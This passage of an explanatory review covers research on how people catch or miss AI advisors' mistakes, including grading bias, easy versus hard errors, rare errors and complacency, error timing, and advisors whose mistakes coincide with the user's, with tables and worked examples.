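| Suggested mark | From a colleague | From an algorithm | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three points too harsh | 1.38 | 1.58 | +0.30 |
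| Three points too generous | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 |

When the suggested mark was too harsh, teachers left more of the error in place if they thought an algorithm had made it. The difference was 22% after Goulas and colleagues adjusted for teachers' characteristics, subjects and regions, and 14% in the raw averages. When the suggested mark was too generous, the label made no clear difference. That estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the one for harsh marks, but an analysis of all the teachers together found that the label mattered more when the mark was harsh.

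One possible reason is that people take strictness as a sign of competence. Goulas and colleagues argue that teachers let the harsh AI marks stand because they saw the algorithm as able and responsible. But the teachers rated the grader only after choosing their own mark, so some may have been justifying a decision they had already made. Goulas and colleagues also report that teachers rated the algorithm as less able than the colleague even when its mark was harsh, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they deferred to its ability. The ratings do suggest that harshness counted against a colleague but not against the algorithm, since teachers thought less of a harsh colleague than of a generous one but rated the algorithm about the same either way.

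People seem to react similarly to decisions about themselves. Four studies in *For Me or Against Me?* found that people who received an unfavourable decision thought it was fairer, and were more willing to accept it, when it came from an AI rather than a human. If people assume that a machine holds no grudges, they may look for an honest reason for its harsh judgement, whereas they would suspect a colleague of spite. But the teachers were reviewing someone else's mark, so this may not be why they deferred.

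The two marking studies appear to conflict over which direction is easier to correct. The experts who rated videos were somewhat worse at catching harsh errors than generous ones. The Greek teachers ended up closer to the fair mark when the suggestion was too harsh, whether they thought it came from a colleague or an algorithm. Different measurements could explain this, since Dong and colleagues recorded whether experts disagreed with the AI's score, while Goulas and colleagues recorded how far the teachers' final marks were from the fair one. A generous teacher will finish closer to 8 and further from 2, whatever the suggestion. No group of teachers marked the same work without a suggestion, so we can't separate the teachers' generosity from the influence of the advice.

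The comparison between the algorithm and the colleague is the stronger result because it avoids this problem: teachers in both groups saw the same work and the same mark. But each teacher saw only one suggested mark, so the comparison covers catching a single error, and none of them could have noticed that the grader was harsh in general. A teacher who reviewed a whole class's marks would have more chance to see the pattern, but also more time to get used to the harsher standard.

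## Are mistakes on easy questions noticed more than mistakes on hard ones?

Users notice mistakes on easy questions more than mistakes on hard ones, for two possible reasons. Easy mistakes are easier to catch, because most users have only their own knowledge to check answers against, and it covers easy questions better than hard ones. Users may also treat an easy mistake, once caught, as stronger evidence that the advisor is unreliable, just as an accountant who can't add up seems worse than one who misreads an obscure tax rule. The evidence is much stronger for the first reason than for the second.

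People can be right to give extra weight to mistakes on easy questions. Suppose a good advisor gets 99% of easy questions and 70% of hard ones right, while a weak advisor gets 90% and 50%. The weak advisor is then ten times as likely as the good one to get an easy question wrong, but only about 1.7 times as likely to get a hard one wrong. This reasoning depends on the advisors making more mistakes on the questions that people find hard. If each advisor is wrong as often on easy questions as on hard ones, a mistake on an easy question deserves no extra weight.

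The idea that mistakes on easy questions are especially damaging to trust goes back to two experiments that Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson published in 2006. Participants looked for targets with the help of an automated aid. In the first experiment, the aid missed targets on either easy or difficult trials. In the second, it made misses or false alarms, either on difficult trials only or on both easy and difficult trials. People whose aid had failed on easy trials trusted it less, disagreed with it more on difficult trials, and did worse overall. But participants could also spot the aid's errors more readily on easy trials, so they may have noticed more errors, taken each one more seriously, or both.

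### Catching mistakes on easy and hard cases

In *How Accurate Does It Feel?*, Papenmeier, Kern and colleagues (2023) kept the number of mistakes the same and varied how hard they were to catch. Participants read 30 sentences by people describing a jacket or a laptop they wanted to buy. Each sentence came with a label, "jacket" or "laptop", and participants said whether the label was correct. They got no feedback, and the researchers did not tell them who or what had chosen the labels.

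Ten sentences were easy, such as one asking for "lots of pockets and a hood", and everyone in an earlier test had classified them correctly. Ten were difficult, and 70% to 80% of people had classified them correctly. The last ten were nearly impossible, such as "I am going to buy a new cheap one". Three simulated classifiers each mislabelled eight sentences of a single difficulty, so each was right 73% of the time. A fourth made no mistakes. Each classifier had 45 participants.

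| Where the mistakes fell | Mistakes caught, of 8 (estimate) | Labels rejected, of 30 | Mistakes people thought there were, of 30 | Perceived accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy sentences | 8 | 11 | 10 | 66% |
| Difficult sentences | 4 | 6 | 8 | 73% |
| Impossible sentences | 3 | 4 | 7 | 78% |
| No mistakes | – | 3 | 5 | 82% |

The first column of numbers is an estimate from how often people accepted labels of each difficulty, assuming they accepted correct labels as often as the other groups did. People also rejected about a fifth of the correct labels on the impossible sentences, so even the three catches there were partly luck.

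Some participants said they accepted the label whenever they were in doubt, so mistakes on impossible sentences lowered a classifier's perceived accuracy less than mistakes on easy ones. Eight mistakes on impossible sentences lowered it by only 4 points compared with the perfect classifier, while eight on easy sentences lowered it by 16. The true drop was 27 points in both cases. The chatbot experiments are consistent with this, since true claims there had an advantage mainly on questions people felt sure about.

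Papenmeier and colleagues suggest that easy mistakes also come to mind more readily and so affect people's estimates of accuracy more, but their figures give little support to this. If easy mistakes counted extra, people who saw them should have reported more mistakes than the number of labels they rejected. Instead, they rejected about 11 labels and reported about 10 mistakes. The other groups reported more mistakes than the number of labels they rejected, perhaps because they remembered accepting labels they weren't sure of. The differences in perceived accuracy therefore seem to come from how many mistakes people caught.

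### What people infer from a mistake they have seen

In *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025), participants watched scenes of people moving near railway tracks and rated how well an AI had highlighted everyone. Ratings fell by about 30 points when the AI missed people who were barely visible, and by about 12 points more when the missed people were easy to see. Most of the drop was therefore for missing anyone at all. The extra 12 points may be partly because some participants overlooked the barely visible people themselves and so didn't notice the AI's mistake.

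Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, avoided this problem by telling participants whether the AI's answer was right. They used 414 multiple-choice problems from international school mathematics tests and measured difficulty by the share of adults who got each one wrong. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5 answered 82% correctly, and its error rate was about the same at every level of difficulty.

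Participants expected ChatGPT to get 80% of the problems right, which was very close to its actual score. But they expected it to get about 90% of the easiest problems right and 65% of the hardest. Dreyfuss and Raux call this human projection, the assumption that what is hard for people is also hard for an AI.

About 800 participants then saw ChatGPT's answer to one problem, marked right or wrong, and revised their estimate of its chances of solving another. The researchers' estimates imply that a failure on a very easy problem lowered expectations by about 5 percentage points more than a failure on a hard one. A success on a very hard problem raised them by about 13 points more than a success on an easy one. When other participants judged a person instead of ChatGPT, the gap was about 11 points for failures and 16 for successes.

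People seem to treat a mistake on an easy problem as a worse sign than a mistake on a hard one, but only slightly worse when an AI makes it. The experiment may understate this effect because the second problem was always hard. A failure on an earlier hard problem was more directly relevant to it, which could have offset some of the extra weight people gave to failure on an easy one.

Someone who knows nothing else about an AI can reasonably guess that it does worse on problems people find hard. This guess is harmful only if people keep it after seeing evidence against it, so Dreyfuss and Raux ran a second experiment to test whether they do. In each of 60 rounds, 117 participants gave a problem to either a randomly chosen person or an AI, then learned whether their pick had solved it. People solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of both. The best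 policy was therefore to use the AI only for hard problems.

The researchers presented the AI to half of the participants as "Morgan", with a human-like logo and answers that appeared as if someone were typing them. The other half saw the same AI described as a black box. At the end, 34% of those with Morgan chose it for both kinds of problem, compared with 15% of those with the black box. The share who made the best choice was 55% with Morgan and 73% with the black box. This second result is less certain, because in an earlier sample of 309 people, who got less information about how hard the problems were, describing the AI as a black box also made people less likely to choose it for both kinds of problem but did not lead more of them to the best choice.

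Sixty rounds also provide less evidence than one might expect. An ideal observer would need to see the AI attempt about 80 easy problems to reach odds of 20 to 1 that it solved 66% of them rather than 78%, and participants saw at most 30. The limited evidence may explain some of the bad choices, but it doesn't explain why the human-like presentation led to more of them.

Mistakes can also seem bad because no sensible person would make them. Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 current or expecting parents real errors by Dewey, a chatbot that gives parenting advice. The researchers compared answers that other parents had rated as equally useless but not equally reasonable. For example, if someone asks which brand of car seat to buy, advice on where to install the seat is a more reasonable error than advice on baby food.

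The unreasonable errors lowered parents' estimates of the performance of the chatbot, Dewey, by 80% more than the reasonable ones did. Afterwards, 39% of parents who had seen unreasonable errors asked for a link to Dewey instead of one to parenting articles, compared with 49% of the others. Only about 6 parents in the first group and 15 in the second went on to use it. Dewey's answers were mostly very useful, so the parents who chose the articles had judged it by a few strange mistakes.

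### Bidding for a tool that makes mistakes

*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, April 2026) tested whether an AI tool's mistakes on easy tasks change how much people will pay for it. The 577 participants, all American adults, first watched the tool attempt ten diagrams. For each one, they saw a sketch of the diagram and an imaginary user's written instructions, guessed whether the tool would succeed, and then saw the result. The diagrams ranged from three boxes in a row to seven boxes with a feature such as a fork.

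The tool failed on one, three or five of the ten diagrams, depending on the group. It failed on either the simplest diagrams or the most complex ones. Participants then saw a summary that included the percentage of errors.

Next, participants bid for the chance to use the tool on eight new diagrams, earning 50 cents for each one they got it to produce. For each diagram, the computer drew a random price. Anyone who had bid at least that much used the tool and paid the price drawn, not their bid. Under these rules, people do best by bidding what they think the chance is worth. For example, someone who expects to succeed 60% of the time and doesn't mind the risk should bid 30 cents.

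The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. It was 23 cents when the errors were on easy diagrams and 25 cents when they were on hard ones, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The gap was no wider after several errors than after one, although the researchers had expected it to be.

Participants responded weakly even to the number of errors. If they expected to succeed as often as the tool had in the demonstration, they should have bid 45 cents after one error and 25 cents after five, a drop of 20 cents. Their bids fell by only 6 cents. This may be partly because participants had to write their own instructions for the new diagrams, so their success also depended on a skill they couldn't judge from the demonstration.

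Anthis and colleagues showed participants every error, so nobody could overlook the hard ones. The experiment tests whether an easy mistake lowers trust more than a hard one once people know about it, not whether it is easier to catch. In ordinary use, an advisor that made the same mistakes might well lose more trust over the easy ones, simply because users would miss many of the hard ones.

The result from Anthis and colleagues also does not rule out a modest effect. They chose their sample size to detect a difference of about 5 cents, which is nearly as large as the whole drop between one error and five. In Dreyfuss and Raux's experiment, a failure on an easy question lowered expectations by about 5 percentage points more than a failure on a hard one, which would be worth 2.5 cents when the reward is 50 cents. An effect of that size is compatible with the result from Anthis and colleagues,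 so the two studies do not really conflict.

Average bids could also hide what people had learned. Two of the new diagrams were relatively easy, two were hard and four were in between. A participant who noticed that the tool failed on easy diagrams should have bid less for those and more for the hard ones, while a participant who noticed the opposite pattern should have done the reverse. Their average bids could easily be the same even if both understood exactly where the tool went wrong.

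Two other results hint that easy mistakes matter more to some people or on some measures. Participants rated how useful they found AI in general before and after the experiment, and easy errors hurt these ratings more than hard errors did. Among people who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI, those who had seen five easy errors also bid less than those who had seen five hard ones. This second finding comes from an exploratory analysis of many subgroups, so it needs to be replicated. A plausible explanation is that people who follow AI have probably heard that it can fail at simple things, so a failure on a simple diagram would not surprise them much.

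Anthis and colleagues suggest that people care how clearly they can see where a tool fails, as well as whether it fails where they expected. People readily rely on a calculator, even though it is nothing like a person, because they know what it can do. In this experiment, a pattern of failures on the simplest diagrams was about as easy to recognise as a pattern of failures on the most complex ones.

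### When an AI's hard questions are not ours

These inferences are risky with language models because how hard a task is for people often doesn't predict whether a model will fail at it. Researchers describe the models' abilities as a jagged frontier. A model may miscount the letters in a common word but still summarise a huge amount of text or write in dozens of languages. Image classifiers can be uneven in a similar way. *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors* reports that models which outperform people overall still differ from them consistently in the mistakes they make.

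When an AI finds different questions hard than people do, its success on a hard question is weak evidence that it will get an easy one right. ChatGPT 3.5 solved most of the mathematics problems that nearly everyone in Dreyfuss and Raux's sample got wrong, but it failed about one in five of the problems that almost everyone got right. That model is long out of date, and its error rate is a poor guide to those of current models. People still risk trusting a model too much on easy questions if it makes mistakes where they would not expect them.

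Vafa and colleagues found similar surprises in 2024 when they compared people's expectations with the answers of Llama-2, another older model. It correctly answered an economics question about saving and spending but got a basic arithmetic question wrong. It also tracked one footballer through a series of position swaps but lost track of another in an almost identical question. In each case, people who had seen the first answer had become more confident that the model would get the second question right.

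The survey behind that study also suggests that people generalise more from an AI's failures than from its successes. For random pairs of questions, the small language model that predicted people's changes of mind estimated a 46% chance that seeing a wrong answer to one question would change what people expected on the other, compared with 32% for a right answer. In one example, seeing an AI correctly answer a simple question about colours would probably not affect what people expected of it on a difficult chemistry question, but seeing it fail would. That inference is sensible if questions that are harder for people are also harder for the AI, but otherwise it is misleading.

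Vafa and colleagues' warning about larger models calls for some caution, though. Of the eight models tested, GPT-4 matched people's expectations best when right and wrong answers mattered equally. It came last when the researchers assumed a user who would rely on a model only if at least 99% sure it would answer correctly. But the models barely differed in that case, with GPT-4 scoring 0.379 and the best model 0.392 on a scale from zero to one.

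*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people can keep believing an AI's abilities are correlated even after seeing that they aren't. Dreyfuss and Raux explored the consequences of this belief in a theoretical model of a firm with one easy and one hard task. The firm knows how well its staff do both, and fully assumes that the AI finds the same task hard. If it tries the AI on the hard task and the AI beats the staff, it concludes that the AI is more able in general and gives it the easy task too. If the AI does worse than the staff, the firm concludes that it is less able in general and stops using it. In the model, the firm never settles on using the AI for only one task, even when that would be best. A firm that has never tried the AI can also stay pessimistic indefinitely, because it sees no results that could change its mind.

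Users cannot easily avoid the problem by asking the AI where it is likely to fail. The Decoder's *The curse of knowledge means smarter AI models aren't better at understanding* reports that models did barely better than chance at predicting their own failures, and that even GPT-5 was unreliable. The models also underestimated how hard questions were for people.

Users are better at recognising mistakes on easy questions, but they can lose this advantage with an uneven advisor if they don't read its easy answers closely. Suppose the insurance clerk asks an advisor 80 easy questions and 20 hard ones, looks up the answers to all the hard ones, and accepts the rest without reading them closely. If the advisor makes eight mistakes on hard questions and two on easy ones, as a person might, the clerk finds eight of the ten. If it is wrong on a tenth of each kind, it makes two mistakes on hard questions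 and eight on easy ones. The clerk then finds only two and misses eight that they could have recognised without looking anything up.

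## Does it matter how rare the mistakes are and when they come?

People tend to catch a smaller share of an AI advisor's mistakes when the mistakes are rare. They usually still miss fewer mistakes in total, because there are fewer to miss, but they learn less about how often the advisor is wrong. People also easily overlook a mistake that comes after a long run of correct advice, especially if they have other work to do, while several mistakes in a row can make them cautious long after the advice has become reliable again.

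### When checking seldom pays

Checking an advisor that is nearly always right takes time and rarely turns up a mistake. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI. One of them described examining a system's work at first and then stopping: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

Stopping can be sensible. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models a worker who checks AI drafts and wants to lose as little time as possible overall. Suppose that an error in a draft takes five minutes to find on average and ten minutes to repair, but costs 600 minutes if the draft goes out with the error in it. The longer the worker has looked without finding anything, the less likely another minute is to turn something up. The worker should stop when another minute of checking would save less than a minute on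 average, which gives

checking time = κ ln(q/q†), where q† = κ/(c − R)

Here q is the share of drafts with an error, κ is the five minutes it takes to find one, c is the 600 minutes, and R is the ten minutes. The break-even error rate, q†, is 5/590, or about 0.85%. If the AI makes errors less often than that, checking takes more time than it saves. The table applies the formula to five AIs.

| Drafts with an error | Checking time per draft | Share of errors caught | Errors that get through, per 1,000 drafts |
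|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 16 minutes | 96% | 8.5 |
| 5% | 9 minutes | 83% | 8.5 |
| 2% | 4 minutes | 58% | 8.5 |
| 1% | 1 minute | 15% | 8.5 |
| 0.5% | None | 0% | 5 |

Until an AI is good enough to need no checking, improving it saves this worker time but does not reduce the number of errors that get through. So a worker who catches a small share of errors isn't necessarily lazy. But the calculation assumes that the worker knows the error rate. A worker who thinks the AI makes errors in 2% of drafts when it actually makes them in 20% will check for four minutes instead of 16 and miss about 85 errors per 1,000 drafts. By Lijo's calculation, the worker would also have to check 352 drafts and find no errors to be 95% confident that the error rate is below break-even and the AI needs no checking.

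Lijo tested the model only on AI reviewers, so we don't know how closely people follow it. The reviewers did check less when they believed errors were rarer, but they tended to check either everything or nothing. When Lijo told them errors were ten times rarer than they really were, they checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when they knew the true rate.

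In many jobs, an undetected error harms someone other than the person checking the work. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who conclude that the pay needed to keep people checking rises sharply as an AI becomes more reliable. Suppose an employer pays reviewers for each error they find. A reviewer who checks 50 outputs will find about ten errors if the AI is wrong 20% of the time, but only about one if it is wrong 2% of the time. At the lower error rate, the employer would have to pay ten times as much per error to make the work equally worthwhile.

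### When there is seldom anything to find

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even if they look at every case. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect, where prevalence is the share of cases that contain a target. For someone checking AI advice, the target is a wrong answer.

*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed experiments in which students classified images of white blood cells as cancerous or healthy. The researchers told the students what share of the cells was cancerous, and gave no feedback after the practice rounds. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, students missed 51.1% of them. A majority vote of seven students missed even more, because voting strengthens the most common answer and most students were missing the cancerous cells.

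In visual searches, untrained people can miss 40% or more of the targets when at most one case in ten contains one, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. Experience doesn't remove this low-prevalence effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence of it in trained radiologists, airport security staff and drivers watching for hazards. *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It* concludes that the effect could account for a substantial part of the cancers that breast screening misses.

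People miss more targets when targets are rare partly because they become less willing to report one, as *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* explains. The same reluctance leads to fewer false alarms. They also decide more quickly that nothing is there and look at fewer of the objects in each image.

A person who wants to be right as often as possible should raise their threshold when targets are rare. Take someone who can tell wrong advice from right with a d′ of 1.5, as in the example near the start, on questions with two possible answers. If the advisor is wrong 20% of the time, this person will get the most answers right with a threshold that catches about 43% of its mistakes. If it is wrong 2% of the time, the best threshold catches only about 3%, because lowering it further would lead them to override more additional right answers than wrong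 ones. This strategy is bad when a missed target does much more harm than a false alarm, as with a tumour or a bomb.

Most experiments on the prevalence effect had no AI advisor, and there is little direct evidence on how an AI's error rate affects the share of its mistakes that people catch. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* varied the error rate from 10% to 50%, but measured how much people would pay for the tool. It is reasonable to expect the prevalence effect to carry over to AI advice, since users also look through many good cases for a few bad ones.

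### Fewer mistakes, but a larger share undetected

Suppose, hypothetically, that one advisor is wrong in 200 of 1,000 outputs and its user catches 60% of the mistakes, leaving 80 undetected. Another advisor is wrong in 20 of 1,000 outputs, but its user has become less watchful and catches only 30% of the mistakes, leaving 14 undetected. The second user misses a larger share of the mistakes (70% rather than 40%) but fewer in total.

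In most cases, the more reliable advisor is therefore still the better one to use, even if a worse one would keep its user alert. This holds unless each undetected mistake does nearly six times as much harm, which could happen if people stop keeping a backup or lose the skill to put things right.

Catching a smaller share of the mistakes makes it harder to notice how unreliable the advisor is. The first user sees an error rate of 12% when the true rate is 20%, while the second sees 0.6%, less than a third of the true 2%. The second user would also be slower to notice if the advisor got worse. If its error rate tripled to 6%, an ideal observer who knew they still caught 30% of the mistakes would need about 380 outputs to reach odds of 20 to 1 that the rate had tripled, compared with about 190 for one who caught 60%.

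### Waiting for a failure

In *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996), Molloy and Parasuraman used a flight simulation to test the extreme case, in which the automation fails only once. One group watched an automated engine monitor while steering and managing fuel, another only watched the monitor, and a third did a simple watching task. In the group with three jobs, more people caught the failure if it came in the first ten minutes of a half-hour session than in the last ten. That group was also worse at catching it than people who had to spot engine faults themselves.

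The decline could be due to growing trust in the automation or to fading attention. Fading attention probably played some part, because people doing the simple watching task also got worse at it. But Molloy and Parasuraman report that people who only had to watch the engine monitor caught the failure equally often early and late. They saw the same flawless record as the group with several tasks, so trust alone can't explain why that group got worse. More likely, people with several tasks gradually shift their attention away from the one that seems to need no supervision.

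Earlier experiments with the same kind of simulation tested whether people watch more closely when the automation's reliability keeps changing. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, had 24 adults steer and manage fuel by hand while the automation monitored four gauges. There were 16 malfunctions every ten minutes. The automation fixed either 14 or nine of them, and the person had ten seconds to catch each of the others. The number it fixed stayed the same for some people and alternated every ten minutes for others.

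People whose automation alternated between higher and lower reliability were soon catching more than 80% of the malfunctions it missed, while people whose automation had constant reliability did much worse. Both kinds of automation failed equally often on average, so the pattern of failures mattered, not just their frequency. When reliability was constant, it made no clear difference whether the automation missed two malfunctions every ten minutes or seven. This counts slightly against the idea that people miss more failures when failures are rarer. But the researchers had split 24 people into four groups, so they could easily have overlooked an effect, and even the more reliable automation missed one malfunction in eight, so its failures were not very rare.

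In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) tested 40 people over four 30-minute sessions. After about 20 minutes, people using automation with constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting its failures than people using automation with alternating reliability. When monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently under both conditions.

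The researchers think this happens because people who see the same behaviour repeatedly form an opinion of a system early and stop revising it. Changes in reliability would keep them revising it. The same could be true of AI advisors, although a chatbot's user reads one answer at a time instead of watching four gauges while steering. The comparison with single-task monitoring suggests that someone who only reviews AI output might stay alert for longer than someone who reviews it between other jobs.

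### After a visible failure

If a change in reliability keeps people alert, a single obvious failure might do so too. Dissanayake and colleagues tested this with a modern AI coding agent that wrote Python functions. The 36 participants each did six tasks, in two rounds of three, and decided when the code was ready to hand over. In each round, the agent's code was correct on one task and visibly wrong on another, where it failed the automatic checks. On the third task it had a silent defect, which passed the checks but broke one of the requirements. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

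Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects. When a silent defect came directly after a visible failure, they fixed 12 of 24. When the agent completed one task correctly between the two, they fixed 1 of 11. A visible failure may therefore make people more careful for one task, and one success may be enough to reassure them.

Eleven tasks done by six people are weak evidence for this conclusion. Participants also fixed about 39% of the silent defects that came before the visible failure in a round. If the effect of a failure simply wore off, people should have returned to about that rate, not fallen to 9%. The silent defects also differed greatly in difficulty, with success rates from 8% to 75% across tasks. The difference between 12 of 24 and one of 11 remained after adjusting for this, but with so few cases, chance could still have exaggerated it.

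Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't. Some of the extra time would have gone into the repair itself. People who missed a defect were mostly unaware of it, and in 79% of these cases they rated their confidence in the code at four or five out of five. After the first round, the researchers showed everyone how their code had actually performed. The share of silent defects that people fixed then rose from 28% to 51%, though practice may have contributed.

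### Early mistakes and late ones

If an advisor's accuracy never changes, the order of its mistakes should not affect an ideal observer's final opinion of it. If its accuracy may have changed, late mistakes should count for more, because the latest cases are the best guide to its current accuracy. People who know the subject sometimes give early mistakes more weight instead.

*The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust* (2020) compared people who saw an intelligent system make its mistakes early with people who saw it do well at first. Among experienced participants, those who saw the mistakes first began with low trust, which rose only slightly when the system improved. Eight of the 27 said they had come to trust it a little more. Those who saw it do well first lost more trust later but were less inclined to give up on the system. First impressions affected only people with some knowledge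 of the subject, perhaps because the others could not tell that the early answers were wrong.

If mistakes come early, a knowledgeable user may therefore notice that an advisor is unreliable, but may also keep rejecting its advice after it has improved. If they come late, the user may excuse them as exceptions and keep trusting an unreliable advisor.

*Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists' Trust*, an experiment in which an AI identified pills, also suggests that later mistakes affect trust less. Each wrong identification changed pharmacists' trust by an average of 15.8 points, compared with 3.0 for each right one. The effect of a wrong identification shrank by about 0.4 points each time, so the tenth would change trust by three or four points less than the first.

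A mistake therefore lowered trust about as much as five right answers raised it, compared with eight for the ideal observer in the earlier example. At the pharmacists' average rates, trust would stay roughly steady with an advisor that was right 84% of the time and would fall with a worse one.

Other findings on timing are less consistent. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, clinicians' trust fell during one series of cases but stayed fairly stable during another. The two series contained different cases, so the order of the mistakes may not explain the difference. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, a review, found little research on the timing of errors, and the results conflicted.

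### Several mistakes in a row

An observer can learn more from a run of mistakes than from the same mistakes spread out. If an advisor makes five mistakes at random points in 60 cases, the chance that all five come in a row is about 1 in 100,000. Someone who sees such a run therefore has good reason to think something has gone wrong with the advisor, at least for the moment.

In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) showed participants 60 questions, each with a simulated AI's answer and its stated confidence. The researchers invented the questions so that nobody could look up the answers. For each question, participants judged whether the AI was right, bet up to ten cents on that judgement, and then got feedback.

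The AI was normally right 70% of the time, and its confidence was a good guide to whether an answer was right. For one group, it gave five wrong answers in a row after the tenth question, all with 70% to 100% confidence, then returned to normal for the remaining 45 questions. This group bet an average of 5 cents, compared with 7 cents in a group that saw no such run. They also judged 78% of the AI's answers correctly, compared with 89% in the other group.

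The researchers then varied the length of the run. The table shows how often people judged the AI correctly after the run, how much they were betting by the end, and what they won from the 19th question on.

| Confident wrong answers in a row | Correct judgements up to question 40 | Correct judgements after question 40 | Average bet after question 40 | Winnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 92% | 6.8 cents | 207 cents |
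| 1 | 87% | 88% | 6.4 cents | 188 cents |
| 3 | 84% | 82% | 5.9 cents | 193 cents |
| 5 | 86% | 90% | 5.3 cents | 158 cents |
| 7 | 80% | 86% | 5.5 cents | 147 cents |
| 9 | 72% | 84% | 5.8 cents | 118 cents |

People who saw no run of wrong answers learned to use the AI's confidence about as well as anyone could. Under the simulation's settings, the best possible rule would be right about 91% of the time. People who saw long runs judged much worse at first but mostly improved by the end. Their bets did not recover in the same way. After question 40, people who had seen five wrong answers in a row judged correctly 90% of the time but still bet 1.5 cents less than those who had seen no such run.

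Some of this caution was reasonable, because an AI that has suddenly failed once may do so again. But it also cost people money. Someone who is right 90% of the time gains an average of 8 cents on every ten-cent bet, so even the people who saw no run of mistakes would have won more, on average, by betting more.

In a game of 60 questions, a single confident mistake had no clear effect on how much people bet. But Han and Ko (2025) found in *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory* that one mistake by a financial advisor substantially reduced trust. Their participants saw only three rounds of advice, so one mistake made up a much larger part of the advisor's record.

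### Advice that gets worse and then recovers

Outside the laboratory, an advisor is more likely to get gradually worse than to be wrong five times in a row. Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, studied a gradual decline with 131 people, who sorted either geometric shapes or real and AI-generated pictures. Participants first did the task alone, then in a later session with advice from a simulated AI. The advice was right about 90% of the time for the first 72 cases, fell to 75%, 60% and 45% in successive blocks of 24, and returned to 90% for the last 72.

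Participants rated their trust and distrust five times during the study. Ratings barely changed after the drop to 75%. By the next rating, after the blocks at 60% and 45%, trust had fallen and distrust had risen, and neither recovered when the advice improved. The paper's abstract says the opposite, that trust rose and distrust fell after the decline. This appears to be a slip, because the paper's conclusion and a summary by TRR 318, the research centre behind the study, both match the results.

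Peters and Scharlau mention feedback only for practice rounds, so people seem to have noticed the decline by using what they knew about the task. They were not especially slow to notice it, because even an ideal observer with feedback would need about 32 cases to tell 75% accuracy from 90% with odds of 20 to 1, and that block had only 24.

People's use of the advice recovered even though their trust didn't. Their ability to sort the images, measured as d′, fell from 2.0 to about 1.3 or 1.4 while the advice was bad, then returned to 2.0. The fall shows they were still following some of the wrong advice after they had begun to distrust the AI. In the betting game, too, people's judgements mostly recovered while their bets stayed low. Lingering doubt may show up more readily in a rating or a bet than in a binary choice to take or reject the advice.

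The researchers had also told half of the participants to stay sceptical and decide for themselves when to rely on the AI, but this didn't help. Participants' d′ was higher with the AI than alone by 0.85 in the sceptical group and 0.89 in the other. The instruction encouraged people to doubt the advice but did little to help them decide which advice to doubt. The sceptical group gained less from right advice, and any reduction in the harm from wrong advice was small enough to be due to chance.

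A warning may still make people more likely to notice that an AI makes mistakes at all. In the 2026 tissue experiment by Vicente and Matute, 93% of participants warned that the AI could be wrong said afterwards that they had detected errors, compared with 82% of those who weren't warned. But the warning made no clear difference to how many errors people thought there were. Those who had noticed errors put the AI's error rate at 24% on average with the warning and 21% without it.

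## What if the advisor is wrong where the user is wrong?

People without feedback often judge an AI advisor by how often it agrees with them. This works reasonably well if the advisor's mistakes are independent of theirs, but fails if the advisor tends to be wrong on the same questions as they are, because they then take its mistakes as confirmation.

Suppose a user answers two-choice questions and is right 70% of the time. The user and the advisor agree when both are right, and also when both are wrong, since there is only one wrong answer to choose. If the user's error rate is u, the advisor's is v, and both are wrong on a share w of the questions, then both are right on 1 − u − v + w of them. Adding the questions that both get wrong gives

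agreement = 1 − u − v + 2w

A perfect advisor agrees with this user on 70% of questions, because it disagrees whenever the user is wrong. An advisor that is right 80% of the time and makes independent mistakes agrees on 62%. But if all its mistakes fall on questions the user also gets wrong, it agrees on 90%.

| Advisor | Advisor right | Both wrong | Agreement | Advisor's mistakes on questions the user gets right |
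|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | 70% | – |
| Independent mistakes | 80% | 6% | 62% | 14 of 20 |
| All mistakes shared with the user | 80% | 20% | 90% | 0 of 20 |
| No mistakes shared with the user | 80% | 0% | 50% | 20 of 20 |
| Repeats the user's answer | 70% | 30% | 100% | 0 of 30 |

A user who judged advisors by agreement would prefer the advisor that shares their mistakes to the perfect one, and would most prefer an advisor that only repeated their own answers. In 100 questions, the user disagrees with the advisor that shares their mistakes only ten times, and the advisor is right in all ten cases. If those disagreements made the user suspicious, the user would be doubting correct advice.

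A user who knows their own error rate could still notice that the advisor agrees with them too often. If they are right 70% of the time, an advisor whose mistakes are independent of theirs can agree with them on at most 70% of questions. If the advisor agrees on 90%, both must be wrong on at least 20%. An ideal observer would need about 26 questions to tell 90% agreement from 70%. But a user who wrongly believed they were right 90% of the time would see the 90% agreement they expected from a perfect advisor.

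### Agreement when the user feels sure

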